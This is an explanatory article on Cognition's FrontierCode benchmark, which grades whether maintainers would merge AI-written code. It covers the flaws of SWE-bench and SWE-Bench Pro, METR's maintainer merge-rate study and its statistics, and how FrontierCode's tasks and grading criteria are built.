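# FrontierCode: Cognition's benchmark of whether AI-written code would be merged

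## What coding benchmarks measured before FrontierCode

FrontierCode is a benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks, for AI systems that write software. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, announced it on June 8, 2026. A coding agent is a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code on its own. Older benchmarks mostly checked whether an agent's code worked. Cognition set a stricter standard, which is whether the people who run a software project would accept the AI's change into it. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Introducing FrontierCode*, "Would the maintainer actually merge this PR?" The newsletter Latent Space (2026), which contributed to the project, traced the name to FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

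The figure that over half of AI-written changes are unmergeable comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study in which maintainers reviewed patches for an older benchmark. Headlines have linked the figure to FrontierCode, which is a separate project.

### From pull request to merge

A software project keeps its code in a repository, which contains the files and a record of every change to them. Each recorded change is called a commit, and a developer can restore the code exactly as it was at any commit. Many open-source projects keep their repositories on the website GitHub, where outsiders can report bugs and offer fixes.

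A change usually starts with an issue, a written bug report or feature request. A contributor copies the code, edits it, and opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to add the edits to the project. The added, changed and deleted lines make up the patch. The project's servers then run its automated tests, small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. They usually also run a linter, which checks formatting and flags suspicious code.

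Next a maintainer, someone with authority to accept or reject changes, reads the patch. Reviewers look for defects, check that the patch meets the project's standards and protect the long-term quality of the code, according to *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026). The maintainer often asks for changes, and the contributor revises the patch, sometimes over several rounds. If satisfied, the maintainer merges the pull request, and the patch becomes part of the main code, which the project's team has to maintain.

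A reviewer can notice problems in how a contributor wrote the code, such as a patch that duplicates an existing function or rewrites files unrelated to the issue. Tests can miss these problems because they only check what the program does when it runs.

Three more terms are common in comparisons of AI coding systems. The harness is the software around the model that lets it read files, run commands and edit code; Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin as examples. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that changing only the harness raised GPT-4o's score on the same benchmark from 23% to 33.2%. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before and while it acts. An LLM judge is a language model that grades a patch against a written criterion, such as "the new code follows the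 project's naming conventions". FrontierCode uses one for part of its grading, whereas SWE-bench and its successors, the dominant benchmarks before it, relied on tests alone.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned merged pull requests into coding tasks. A merged pull request that resolves an issue comes with a description of the problem, a fix that a maintainer accepted and, if the contributor was conscientious, tests for the fix. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

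One of them comes from the web framework Django, and it shows how the grading works:

1. The agent receives the text of a real issue. Here a user complains that Django's login function queries the database even when it has no username to look up.
2. It also receives the whole repository at the base commit, the state of the code just before the human fix.
3. The agent edits the code, and its edits become the patch. The human contributor's patch made the function return early if the username or password was missing.
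4. The grader applies the agent's patch and runs the fail-to-pass tests. These fail on the old code and should pass once someone has fixed the problem.
5. It also runs the pass-to-pass tests, which worked before the change and should still work after it. They show whether the patch has broken something else.

The agent never sees the tests. It resolves a task only if every test in both groups passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks resolved. Among the first scores, the best was Claude 2's 1.96% in 2023. A search program chose which files to show the model from codebases that averaged 438,000 lines.

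The method appeals largely because it costs little to run and needs no human grader. But SWE-bench judges every proposed fix with tests that the contributor wrote to check one particular fix, and this causes much of the later trouble.

OpenAI tried to repair SWE-bench in 2024. Some of its tests were so specific that hardly any agent could pass them. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue reported that an option called `copy` had no effect. The test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording that developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not read. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests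 that might fail valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

The new set kept the 12 repositories and the grading rule, and nearly half of its tasks came from Django. Amazon classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes in an analysis that Brand and Denain cite. The developers who screened the tasks for OpenAI judged that about 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

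Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) was designed to address the small tasks and famous repositories of earlier benchmarks. It has 1,865 problems from 41 repositories and excludes fixes of only a few lines; the reference fixes average 107.4 lines over 4.1 files. To keep the answers out of AI companies' training data, Scale AI took public code only under copyleft licences, which it expected to discourage developers from training on it, and bought private code from startups. It published 731 of the problems and withheld the rest. It also added a list of requirements to each task and told the agent any particular function names the tests called for. Grading still relied on the same two groups of tests. The best model in the first results resolved 43.6% of the public problems, and no model reached 20% on the startups' code.

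### Good patches that fail and bad ones that pass

An automatic grader can accept a bad solution (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative).

Suppose a user opens an issue asking that a shop's checkout refuse negative prices, and the only test tries a price of −1. If an agent writes a patch that refuses only −1, it passes the test even though it accepts −2, so the result is a false positive. Now suppose the test also requires the error message "Price must not be negative", which wasn't in the issue. If another agent's patch refuses every negative price with the message "Negative prices are not allowed", it does everything the user asked for but fails the test, so the result is a false negative.

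The number of false positives in a benchmark depends on what counts as a bad solution. A clumsy patch that works is a correct pass if "bad" means "does not work", but a false positive if it means "a maintainer would reject it". More testing is unlikely to catch such a patch. Lu and colleagues define false positives as wrong solutions that pass, and they claim a rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. But their case for a new benchmark rests at least as much on working patches that no maintainer would want.

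### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified had nearly stopped rising, going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. It published its answer on February 23, 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same.

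One reason was false negatives, where tests rejected correct code. OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct fix did not need. One test for pylint, a Python code checker, imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so the test crashed on valid fixes that used a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, one task came from a pull request to the mathematics library sympy that fixed three issues. The task described one of them but tested all three. The other 5.1% had various other faults.

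The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it had picked because a strong model struggled on them. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the full 500, and OpenAI didn't check the other 362 in this audit. Even so, 16% is well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier from a smaller sample.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the questions and answers in training. All 12 repositories and their old pull requests are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Given only a snippet of the Django login issue, GPT-5.2 wrote out the human fix, including the condition that checks for a missing username or password.

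These two faults make each other worse. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that fails every other correct solution. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and the model solved the task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

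Scores kept rising after OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports a top score of 97.00% in September 2026. That leaves 15 failures among 500 problems, so the leading system must have passed at least 67 of the 82 problems that OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. Memorised answers would explain this, but OpenAI's engineers may also have judged some of the tests too harshly.

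In February OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. It withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then, scores on the 731 public problems had reached 80.3%. Engineers who reviewed the suspicious problems judged 249 of the 731 to be broken, while an AI-assisted check found 200. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates the share at about 30%. Some tests were too strict, as before, but others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged this low coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems.

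OpenAI called for experienced developers to build new benchmarks specifically for testing models, which is roughly how Cognition had built FrontierCode a month earlier. But better tests would solve only part of the problem, because a messy patch that works would still pass even a flawless set of tests.

### Was FrontierCode the first?

In its announcement, Cognition calls FrontierCode the "first benchmark to measure code mergeability". It also wrongly calls the benchmark the "first-ever benchmark measuring code quality".

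Researchers had been grading code quality for years. Kadam dates two such benchmarks, RACE and NoFunEval, to between 2022 and 2024. Both use short, self-contained pieces of code, and their prompts ask for a specific quality, such as readability or speed. Kadam objects that this measures how well a model follows instructions about quality, and so reveals little about the code it writes without such instructions.

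Two benchmarks from March 2026 come closer. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 21 small C++ codebases, each with a requested change that an agent can make either cleanly or by a shortcut. Hidden tests check that the result works, and other hidden checks examine its structure. In one task, the agent has to extend an addition function to more and more types of number, which a single generic definition would handle. In 17 of the study's 23 combinations of model and setup, the agent pasted in a separate copy of the function for each type, which works but fails the structural check. Over the whole benchmark, 64 of 483 attempts (13.3%) passed every functional test but failed on structure. Since only about 36% of attempts passed both kinds of check, those 64 are more than a quarter of the attempts that a benchmark like SWE-bench would have counted as successes.

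*SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures how the quality of agents' code changes as they repeatedly extend their own earlier code to meet new requirements. It has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total, and tracks how much of the code's complexity is concentrated in a few places and how much of the code is redundant. Agents' code got steadily worse on both measures. Instructions to write good code improved the initial versions but did not stop the decline.

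Benchmarks before FrontierCode had already measured code quality, and some had combined tests of behaviour with checks on how the code is written. But researchers decided what good code was, either for small codebases of their own or by general formulas, without input from maintainers of real projects.

The claim about mergeability holds up better. Three months before Cognition's announcement, METR had asked maintainers whether they would merge AI-written code, but that was a one-off study, and METR would have to bring the maintainers back to grade a new model the same way. *MathlibPR* (2026), from May, has "merge-outcome benchmark" in its title, but it tests AI systems as reviewers of pull requests to formal mathematics libraries. It grades their verdicts of merge-ready, not merge-ready or uncertain, rather than code they have written. FrontierCode seems to be the first benchmark to grade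 AI-written patches against merge standards that maintainers set for their own projects, in a form that Cognition can rerun on each new model.

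## Where the "over half unmergeable" figure comes from

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, began checking whether AI-written code was fit to merge because two findings were hard to reconcile. In early 2025 it found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, yet the best models of the time could resolve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. One possible explanation was that the models' patches passed the tests but still needed a lot of work before merging.

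### A first look at 18 issues

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested this explanation on 18 issues from the projects in the slowdown experiment. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve them. METR gave the issues to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then ran the human contributors' tests on the agent's code. The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

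METR's staff then read 15 of the patches, one per issue, and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none of those four included adequate tests for its own changes. Three had missing or substandard documentation, three had problems with formatting, linting or types, and one did not do what the issue required. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four mergeable, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole job.

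In one stdlib-js task, the agent had to write a function that slices text without cutting an emoji in half. The agent's function did the same job as the human one, but it did not use the library's existing function for counting such characters, repeated unnecessary type checks, and lacked proper tests or documentation. METR estimated that the repair would take 15 minutes.

The sample was very small, and METR's own staff reviewed the patches. Even if one patch in ten were ready to merge, a sample of 15 would contain none about a fifth of the time. METR's first chart of the result showed 0% with no margin of error, and METR corrected the chart the next day.

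### What the four maintainers did

For the study of March 10, 2026, METR wrote to maintainers of the SWE-bench repositories, who decide what gets merged, and recruited four. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

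The patches came from test runs that Epoch AI had already done with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR gave the maintainers the 265 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests and assumed that the maintainers would have rejected all those that failed. To check this assumption, METR also had them review 31 failing patches, for a total of 296. The failing patches covered 27 issues, and a valid fix had failed the tests for only one of those issues.

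That check may understate how often the tests reject good code. METR did not pick the 31 patches at random, and OpenAI's audit had found serious faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems two weeks earlier. When a faulty test rejects good code, METR's method counts that code as unmergeable, so the real merge rates may be somewhat higher. METR's results barely changed when it recalculated them using the error rate from its own check.

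The maintainers reviewed the patches in GitHub, on private copies of their projects from when each issue was open. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI, and it removed stray debugging files the agents had left. It asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. The projects' automated checks no longer ran on such old code, so the maintainers had no linter or test results and had to trust METR that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also told them to ignore whether a patch came with its own tests, because nobody had properly asked the agents to write any. This second exception probably helped the models a good deal, since in the 2025 exercise every patch that passed the project's tests lacked adequate tests of its own.

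The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far along the patch was, from 0 to 100%. Several models had attempted the same issues, so the maintainers saw many problems more than once. METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient as they went on.

The blinding was imperfect because maintainers might recognise a human patch already in the project, or guess from its style that a patch came from an AI.

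### Correcting for maintainers who reject good code

Some rejections depend more on the reviewer than on the patch. To estimate how many, METR mixed in 47 golden patches, the original human changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average golden patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of these rejections were probably over minor fixes.

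METR treats 68% as a perfect score and divides every merge rate by it. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the model's corrected score is 34/68, or 50%. METR doesn't adjust the scores from SWE-bench's automatic grader, because all the golden patches pass the tests.

Before the correction, merge rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below the grader's scores, with a standard error of 2.2. After it, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The averages behind these gaps follow from a little algebra. If *g* is the grader's average score and *m* the average uncorrected merge rate, then:

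- *g* − *m* = 34.9
- *g* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *m*/0.68 − *m* = 10.7, so *m* is about 23 and *g* about 58. The models therefore passed the tests on about 58% of the issues, and the maintainers would have merged the models' patches for about 23%. The correction raises the second figure to 33%.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches for arbitrary reasons as often as they reject good human ones. The data provide no way to check this. If maintainers recognised some golden patches and approved them for that reason, the 68% is too high and the models' corrected scores are too low.

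METR's standard error also understates the uncertainty because METR treats the 68% as exact. That figure is based on 47 patches, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 55% and 81%, which would put the corrected gap between about 16 and 30 points.

METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the golden patches met this standard. The models' corrected scores were still roughly half the grader's scores, so minor objections to nearly mergeable patches can't explain most of the gap.

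The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so it is impossible to tell whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

### "Roughly half" or "over half"?

Both phrases describe patches that had already passed the tests, but only "roughly half" includes the correction. Without it, the maintainers would have merged 23 out of every 58 such patches, or about 39%, and rejected the other 61%, which fits "over half". With the correction, the merged share rises to 33 out of 58 and the rejected share falls to about 42%, which METR's own summary generously rounds to "roughly half".

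The share also depends on the model. METR reports that uncorrected merge rates were between a third and a half of the grader's scores, so maintainers rejected half to two-thirds of the passing patches. After the correction, the rejected share is roughly a quarter to a half.

The "over half" figure accurately counts the maintainers' decisions, but it is a poor measure of how bad the code was, because the same maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged.

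Press reports used both versions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* followed METR's summary. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) gave the uncorrected range of half to two-thirds, along with the corrected gap of 24.2 points.

### Why the maintainers rejected patches

Many of the rejected patches did not work. METR had the maintainers sort their rejections into three main groups:

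- **Core functionality:** the patch did not resolve the issue, or it had bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damaged something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch was wordy, ignored the project's conventions or was badly written in some other way.

The Decoder quotes METR saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors. In the Hacker News thread *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged* (mustaphah, 2026), the blogger kqr put the share of test-passing patches with such errors at about a quarter. These patches are false positives by any standard, and better tests would catch many of them.

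The code-quality rejections are easier to dispute. Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that good or bad style "comes down to the maintainer's opinion". One of the rejections METR published was over a comment in the code, and a reader in the Hacker News thread thought such pedantry weakened the whole study. METR's correction is meant to account for this, since a fussy maintainer should be fussy about human patches too, which lowers the 68%. But the correction only works if maintainers are no fussier about AI patches than about human ones.

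The reasons for rejection varied by model. Maintainers would have merged far more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches than of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but they also found that more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests without working. Claude Opus 4 had a merge rate barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but for many issues that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed outright, it produced a patch whose only fault was poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 wrote clearly worse code than the Anthropic models, though it passed nearly as many tests as the best of them.

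METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon according to the tests | Time horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
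| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR describes the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as roughly sevenfold. The exact minutes mean little because SWE-bench gives only broad time ranges for its tasks, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and the tasks are so similar in length that METR had to extrapolate beyond them to find the 50% point. METR is confident in the large difference between the two columns, but not in the change from one model to the next.

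### Are merge rates improving more slowly?

METR also plotted both sets of scores against the models' release dates and fitted a straight line to each. Corrected merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's scores. Without the correction, the difference is 15.5 points a year. The same algebra as before gives annual gains of about 28 points for the grader's scores and 18 for corrected merge rates.

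The evidence for a difference in speed is weak, and METR calls it only suggestive. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the 95% range runs from about −1 to 20, which includes zero. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

That restriction removed only GPT-5, leaving METR with four models to fit a line to. GPT-5 was one of the newest models, and it did well on the tests but badly with the maintainers, so it had pulled down the recent end of the merge-rate line. The results also varied by project. The grader's scores rose faster than merge rates in Sphinx and pytest, while merge rates rose faster in scikit-learn, although that last estimate is noisy.

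Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a much bolder conclusion from the same data. It looks only at merge rates and argues that they have not risen since early 2025. The post compares three ways of describing the five models' merge rates: METR's rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and a flat line. For each one, it leaves out a model, fits the description to the other four, and measures the error in predicting the missing model's rate. It repeats this for every model and averages the squared errors, so a lower number means a better fit.

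The rising line scored 0.0129, the step 0.0117 and the flat line 0.0100. The author concluded from this that language models had not improved at programming "for over a year".

These numbers can't support that conclusion. Their square roots give the typical error, which is about 11 percentage points for the rising line and the step and 10 for the flat line. With only five models, a difference of about one point could easily be chance. Leaving out one of the five can also change the slope of a fitted line a lot but barely changes an average, so the test is biased towards the flat line.

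The winning flat line is also a problem for the post's own argument, because it means no improvement even between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where METR saw a large jump in merge rates and the post's author also saw a step up. A test that misses a jump that large would probably miss smaller gains later.

One reader in the Hacker News thread objected that a straight line makes no sense for percentages because it eventually exceeds 100%. kqr replied that an S-shaped curve looked almost the same over this range and did no better in the comparison. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Are LLMs not getting better?* pointed out a more serious problem. The five models mix flagship and mid-range products from two companies, so the order of their release dates is a poor guide to how the best models were progressing.

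Merge rates also don't capture some progress, because a patch that fails the tests and one that works but needs tidying both count as zero. Claude Opus 4 improved on its predecessor mainly by turning many failures into patches that only needed tidying, which helps developers but hardly changes the merge rate.

The post is right that METR's data don't establish a steady rise after early 2025, but they don't show a standstill either, and they end in September 2025. The author acknowledges in a postscript that newer models may be another step up and that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully.

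### What the study leaves open

METR does not present its result as a limit on what AI can do. Every agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and sends in a better version. The golden patches were the versions that projects finally merged, so comparing them with an agent's first draft puts the agent at a disadvantage. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and that a fairer test would measure how long an agent and a person each take to finish a patch, including the rounds of review.

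The study covers three of SWE-bench's 12 repositories and uses one harness, which Epoch AI has since updated. Models tended to score lower on the old version than AI companies had reported. METR guesses that the harness affected test scores and merge rates about equally, but it didn't check. The three repositories do seem typical in difficulty, since the models' test scores on the 95 issues were close to their scores on all 500.

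The golden patches in METR's sample were also small, averaging about 17 changed lines, compared with over 500 in the 2025 exercise. None of this evidence shows how maintainers would judge larger changes, or code from any model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Project standards could also change as agents write and review more of the code.

Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, expects gaps like this to close quickly. According to The Decoder, he argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall doesn't last. At that rate, models would close the sevenfold gap in Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon in roughly 8 to 17 months, assuming that the length of task a model can finish to a maintainer's satisfaction grows as fast as capabilities in general. METR has too little data to tell whether it does.

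### How FrontierCode got the credit

In Cognition's launch announcement, Lu and colleagues credited METR's experiments with finding that high-scoring models "often produce patches that wouldn't be accepted by human maintainers", but they gave no percentage. They stretched the finding a little by applying it to both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, since METR had studied only Verified.

Latent Space also kept the two projects apart, introducing METR's study with the word "Separately" and giving its title but no figure. In the same sentence, though, the newsletter added that the FrontierCode report had "directly measured and addressed" the problem of false positives. It later contrasted FrontierCode's low scores with the "50%+" that models commonly get on SWE-bench-style tests. A hurried reader could easily confuse that 50%, which is a share of tasks solved, with METR's share of patches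 rejected.

A news aggregator went on to credit FrontierCode with METR's finding in a headline, which it later changed.

The figure could not have come from FrontierCode. The maintainers who worked with Cognition wrote new tasks and grading criteria, and Cognition's announcement contains no merge rate for SWE-bench patches.

The shortened claim that over half of AI-written changes are unmergeable also omits that the patches had passed the tests. If patches that failed the tests are included, METR's maintainers would have rejected about 77% of everything the five models submitted, or 67% after the correction.

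## How the tasks are made and what the agent is given

Cognition asked open-source maintainers to write FrontierCode's tasks by hand, whereas SWE-bench collected its tasks from old pull requests. Version 1.0 has 150 tasks from 36 repositories. Lu and colleagues report that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. At that rate, the whole set took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

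The projects include the chat platform Mattermost, the app builder Budibase, the file uploader Uppy, and Celery, which runs background jobs for Python programs. Each has at least 28,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. Large projects like these tend to have established conventions, and their standards may be stricter than those of a small project or a company's internal code.

Some tasks come from chains of pull requests. A project might add a feature in one pull request, fix a bug in it with a second, and handle a forgotten case in a third. SWE-bench would treat these as three separate tasks, but a FrontierCode author can ask for the finished result in one task. Other tasks began as free-form requests, in which a maintainer describes a change.

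Each task also has a reference solution, which the task's author uses to check the grading. In 60% of version 1.0's tasks, this solution differs from the change that the project merged, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Combining several pull requests probably explains some of the differences. Maintainers may also have wanted to improve on the merged code, since maintainers in METR's study often found fault with merged code.

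The newsletter writer swyx, who worked on the benchmark, said in a Hacker News thread, *FrontierCode* (streamer45), that the tasks originally depended on Devin's own infrastructure and that the team had to convert them before other agents could attempt them.

### Extended, Main and Diamond

Cognition reports results for three nested sets of tasks. Extended contains all 150 tasks, Main contains the hardest 100, and Diamond contains the hardest 50. Latent Space traces the focus on extremely hard problems to FrontierMath.

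Lu and colleagues do not state how they decided which tasks were hardest. They could have asked the maintainers, or they could have run some models and sorted the tasks by score. The published scores hint at the second method. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. Because each set contains the next, a little arithmetic gives its approximate score on each third of the tasks:

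- Hardest 50: 13.4%
- Middle 50: 2 × 34.3 − 13.4 = 55.2%
- Easiest 50: 3 × 51.8 − 2 × 34.3 = 86.8%

The figures are approximate because Cognition reports each model at its best reasoning effort, which may differ between sets. Kimi K2.6, a much weaker open model, shows the same pattern, scoring about 4%, 28% and 79%. To separate the tasks this cleanly, maintainers would have needed a very good sense of what is difficult for AI.

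If Cognition did rank the tasks by models' results, that selection partly explains the low scores on Diamond. Some tasks would be in the set because the models did badly on them by chance, and the same models would do better on a second run. A new model would also have an advantage over the models whose failures were used to choose the tasks.

A task with a faulty check looks just like a very hard one, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. FrontierCode's tasks went through much more review than SWE-bench's, so faulty ones should be far rarer, but any that remain would tend to end up in Diamond.

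### The two parts of a prompt

According to Epoch AI, the agent starts with a copy of the repository and a single issue, and works on its own in a container, an isolated environment on a server. The prompt consists of a task description and the project's rules for tests, formatting and style. Many projects keep such rules in a file called AGENTS.md, which coding agents read before they start.

Cognition's announcement includes one complete prompt, for the C++ project jsonschema. Its task description is only about 50 words long. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it everywhere the program prints a warning. The function must add the prefix "warning:" itself and print to standard error, the channel that programs use for errors and warnings, even if the user has not asked for detailed output.

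The project's rules take up about 130 words:

- **Tests:** the agent must add or edit tests unless existing ones already cover the change. The project writes its tests with GoogleTest or as POSIX shell scripts, and the agent has to register new ones in a particular build file.
- **Formatting:** the agent must run the project's build command, which also reformats the code, and make sure that running it again changes nothing.
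- **Style:** this part only tells the agent which commit to start from.

Lu and colleagues report that their task descriptions are a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's. The comparison seems to leave out the project's rules, which in this example are more than twice as long as the description. The benchmarks still differ in what they tell the agent. Scale AI added detailed requirements to SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to make sure they were solvable, whereas Cognition expects the agent to infer what the maintainer wants from the information a human contributor would have.

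### What the agent has to work out

In the jsonschema task, the agent has to find all the warnings in the code and handle a case that the prompt doesn't mention, which is that some warnings run over several lines. One of the task's blockers, criteria that reduce the whole score to zero if the agent fails them, is that the entire message must go through the new function:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n"
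              << "Use it only for testing.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only for testing.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text. The difference matters only if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()`, for example to save warnings in a file. With the second version, the first line would go to the file, but the other line would still appear on the screen.

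Cognition defends this kind of grading by arguing that models are already very good at following long, careful specifications, while users increasingly want to hand over work with informal instructions. As a contrast, it quotes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, in which the agent has to write a faster version of a Python library. The prompt specifies details as small as whether `1` and `True` count as equal, and describes the hidden tests, including the required speed-up of at least 5,000 times.

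Users rarely say in their requests that new code should reuse existing functions, follow the project's conventions and come with tests that would catch a real bug, although they usually want all three. If a benchmark listed these expectations in its prompts, it would mostly measure how well models follow instructions about quality, which was Kadam's objection to the early code-quality benchmarks.

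When OpenAI screened SWE-bench, it treated unstated requirements as faults, which is close to the opposite of Cognition's approach. OpenAI had good reason to, because an agent can't guess an arbitrary requirement. A human contributor who is unsure can also ask the maintainer. A maintainer who received Claude Opus 4.8's patch would probably leave a comment, and the fix would take a minute. On FrontierCode, the patch scores zero, the same as one that doesn't work.

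Short prompts also make failures harder to interpret, because the agent may have been unable to do the work or may have misjudged what the maintainer wanted. *RealSWE* (2026) can partly separate the two by comparing agents' results on the original task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro with their results on more realistic requests for the same tasks. Cognition's announcement has no such comparison for FrontierCode.

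A reasonable standard is whether a careful newcomer could have discovered the expectation from the request and the existing code. The pylint test that required a function named `get_annotation` fails this standard. The jsonschema criterion meets it because the maintainer asked for every warning to go through one function, and a three-line warning is still one warning. Whether the mistake deserves a zero is more debatable.

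### Smaller patches and stricter criteria

DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, gets much of its difficulty from the size of its tasks. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the 113 tasks from scratch for 91 active repositories. Nobody has submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model can't have learned them from the projects' code. A hand-written program grades each solution by what the code does, regardless of how the agent wrote it.

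The reference solutions average 668 lines, according to Datacurve. The outside survey *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog* reports a median of 612 added lines per solution, a maximum of 1,647, and a median of 38 hidden tests per task.

| | SWE-Bench Pro, public set | DeepSWE | FrontierCode 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 731 | 113 | 150 |
| Repositories | 11 | 91 | 36 |
| Languages | 4 | 5 | about 12 |
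| Average reference solution | 107 to 120 lines | 668 lines | smaller than DeepSWE's |
| Grading | tests | tests | tests, other automatic checks and an LLM judge |
| Can outsiders read the tasks? | yes | yes | no |

Deng and colleagues' lower figure for the length of SWE-Bench Pro's solutions covers the whole benchmark. The higher figure is from Datacurve, which also describes the solutions as single-file changes, although they change about four files on average.

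The figure of 12 languages is an estimate. Lu and colleagues claim that FrontierCode covers three times as many languages as SWE-Bench Pro. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a page from the Center for AI Safety, lists four languages in the public part of that benchmark (Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript). With 150 tasks, FrontierCode would average only about a dozen per language, too few to compare models usefully in any one language.

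Cognition made its tasks harder through the grading criteria rather than by asking for larger changes. Lu and colleagues point out that FrontierCode's patches are smaller than DeepSWE's, yet agents find FrontierCode harder. This is clearly true of Main and Diamond, but those sets contain only the hardest FrontierCode tasks, whereas DeepSWE's scores cover all of its tasks.

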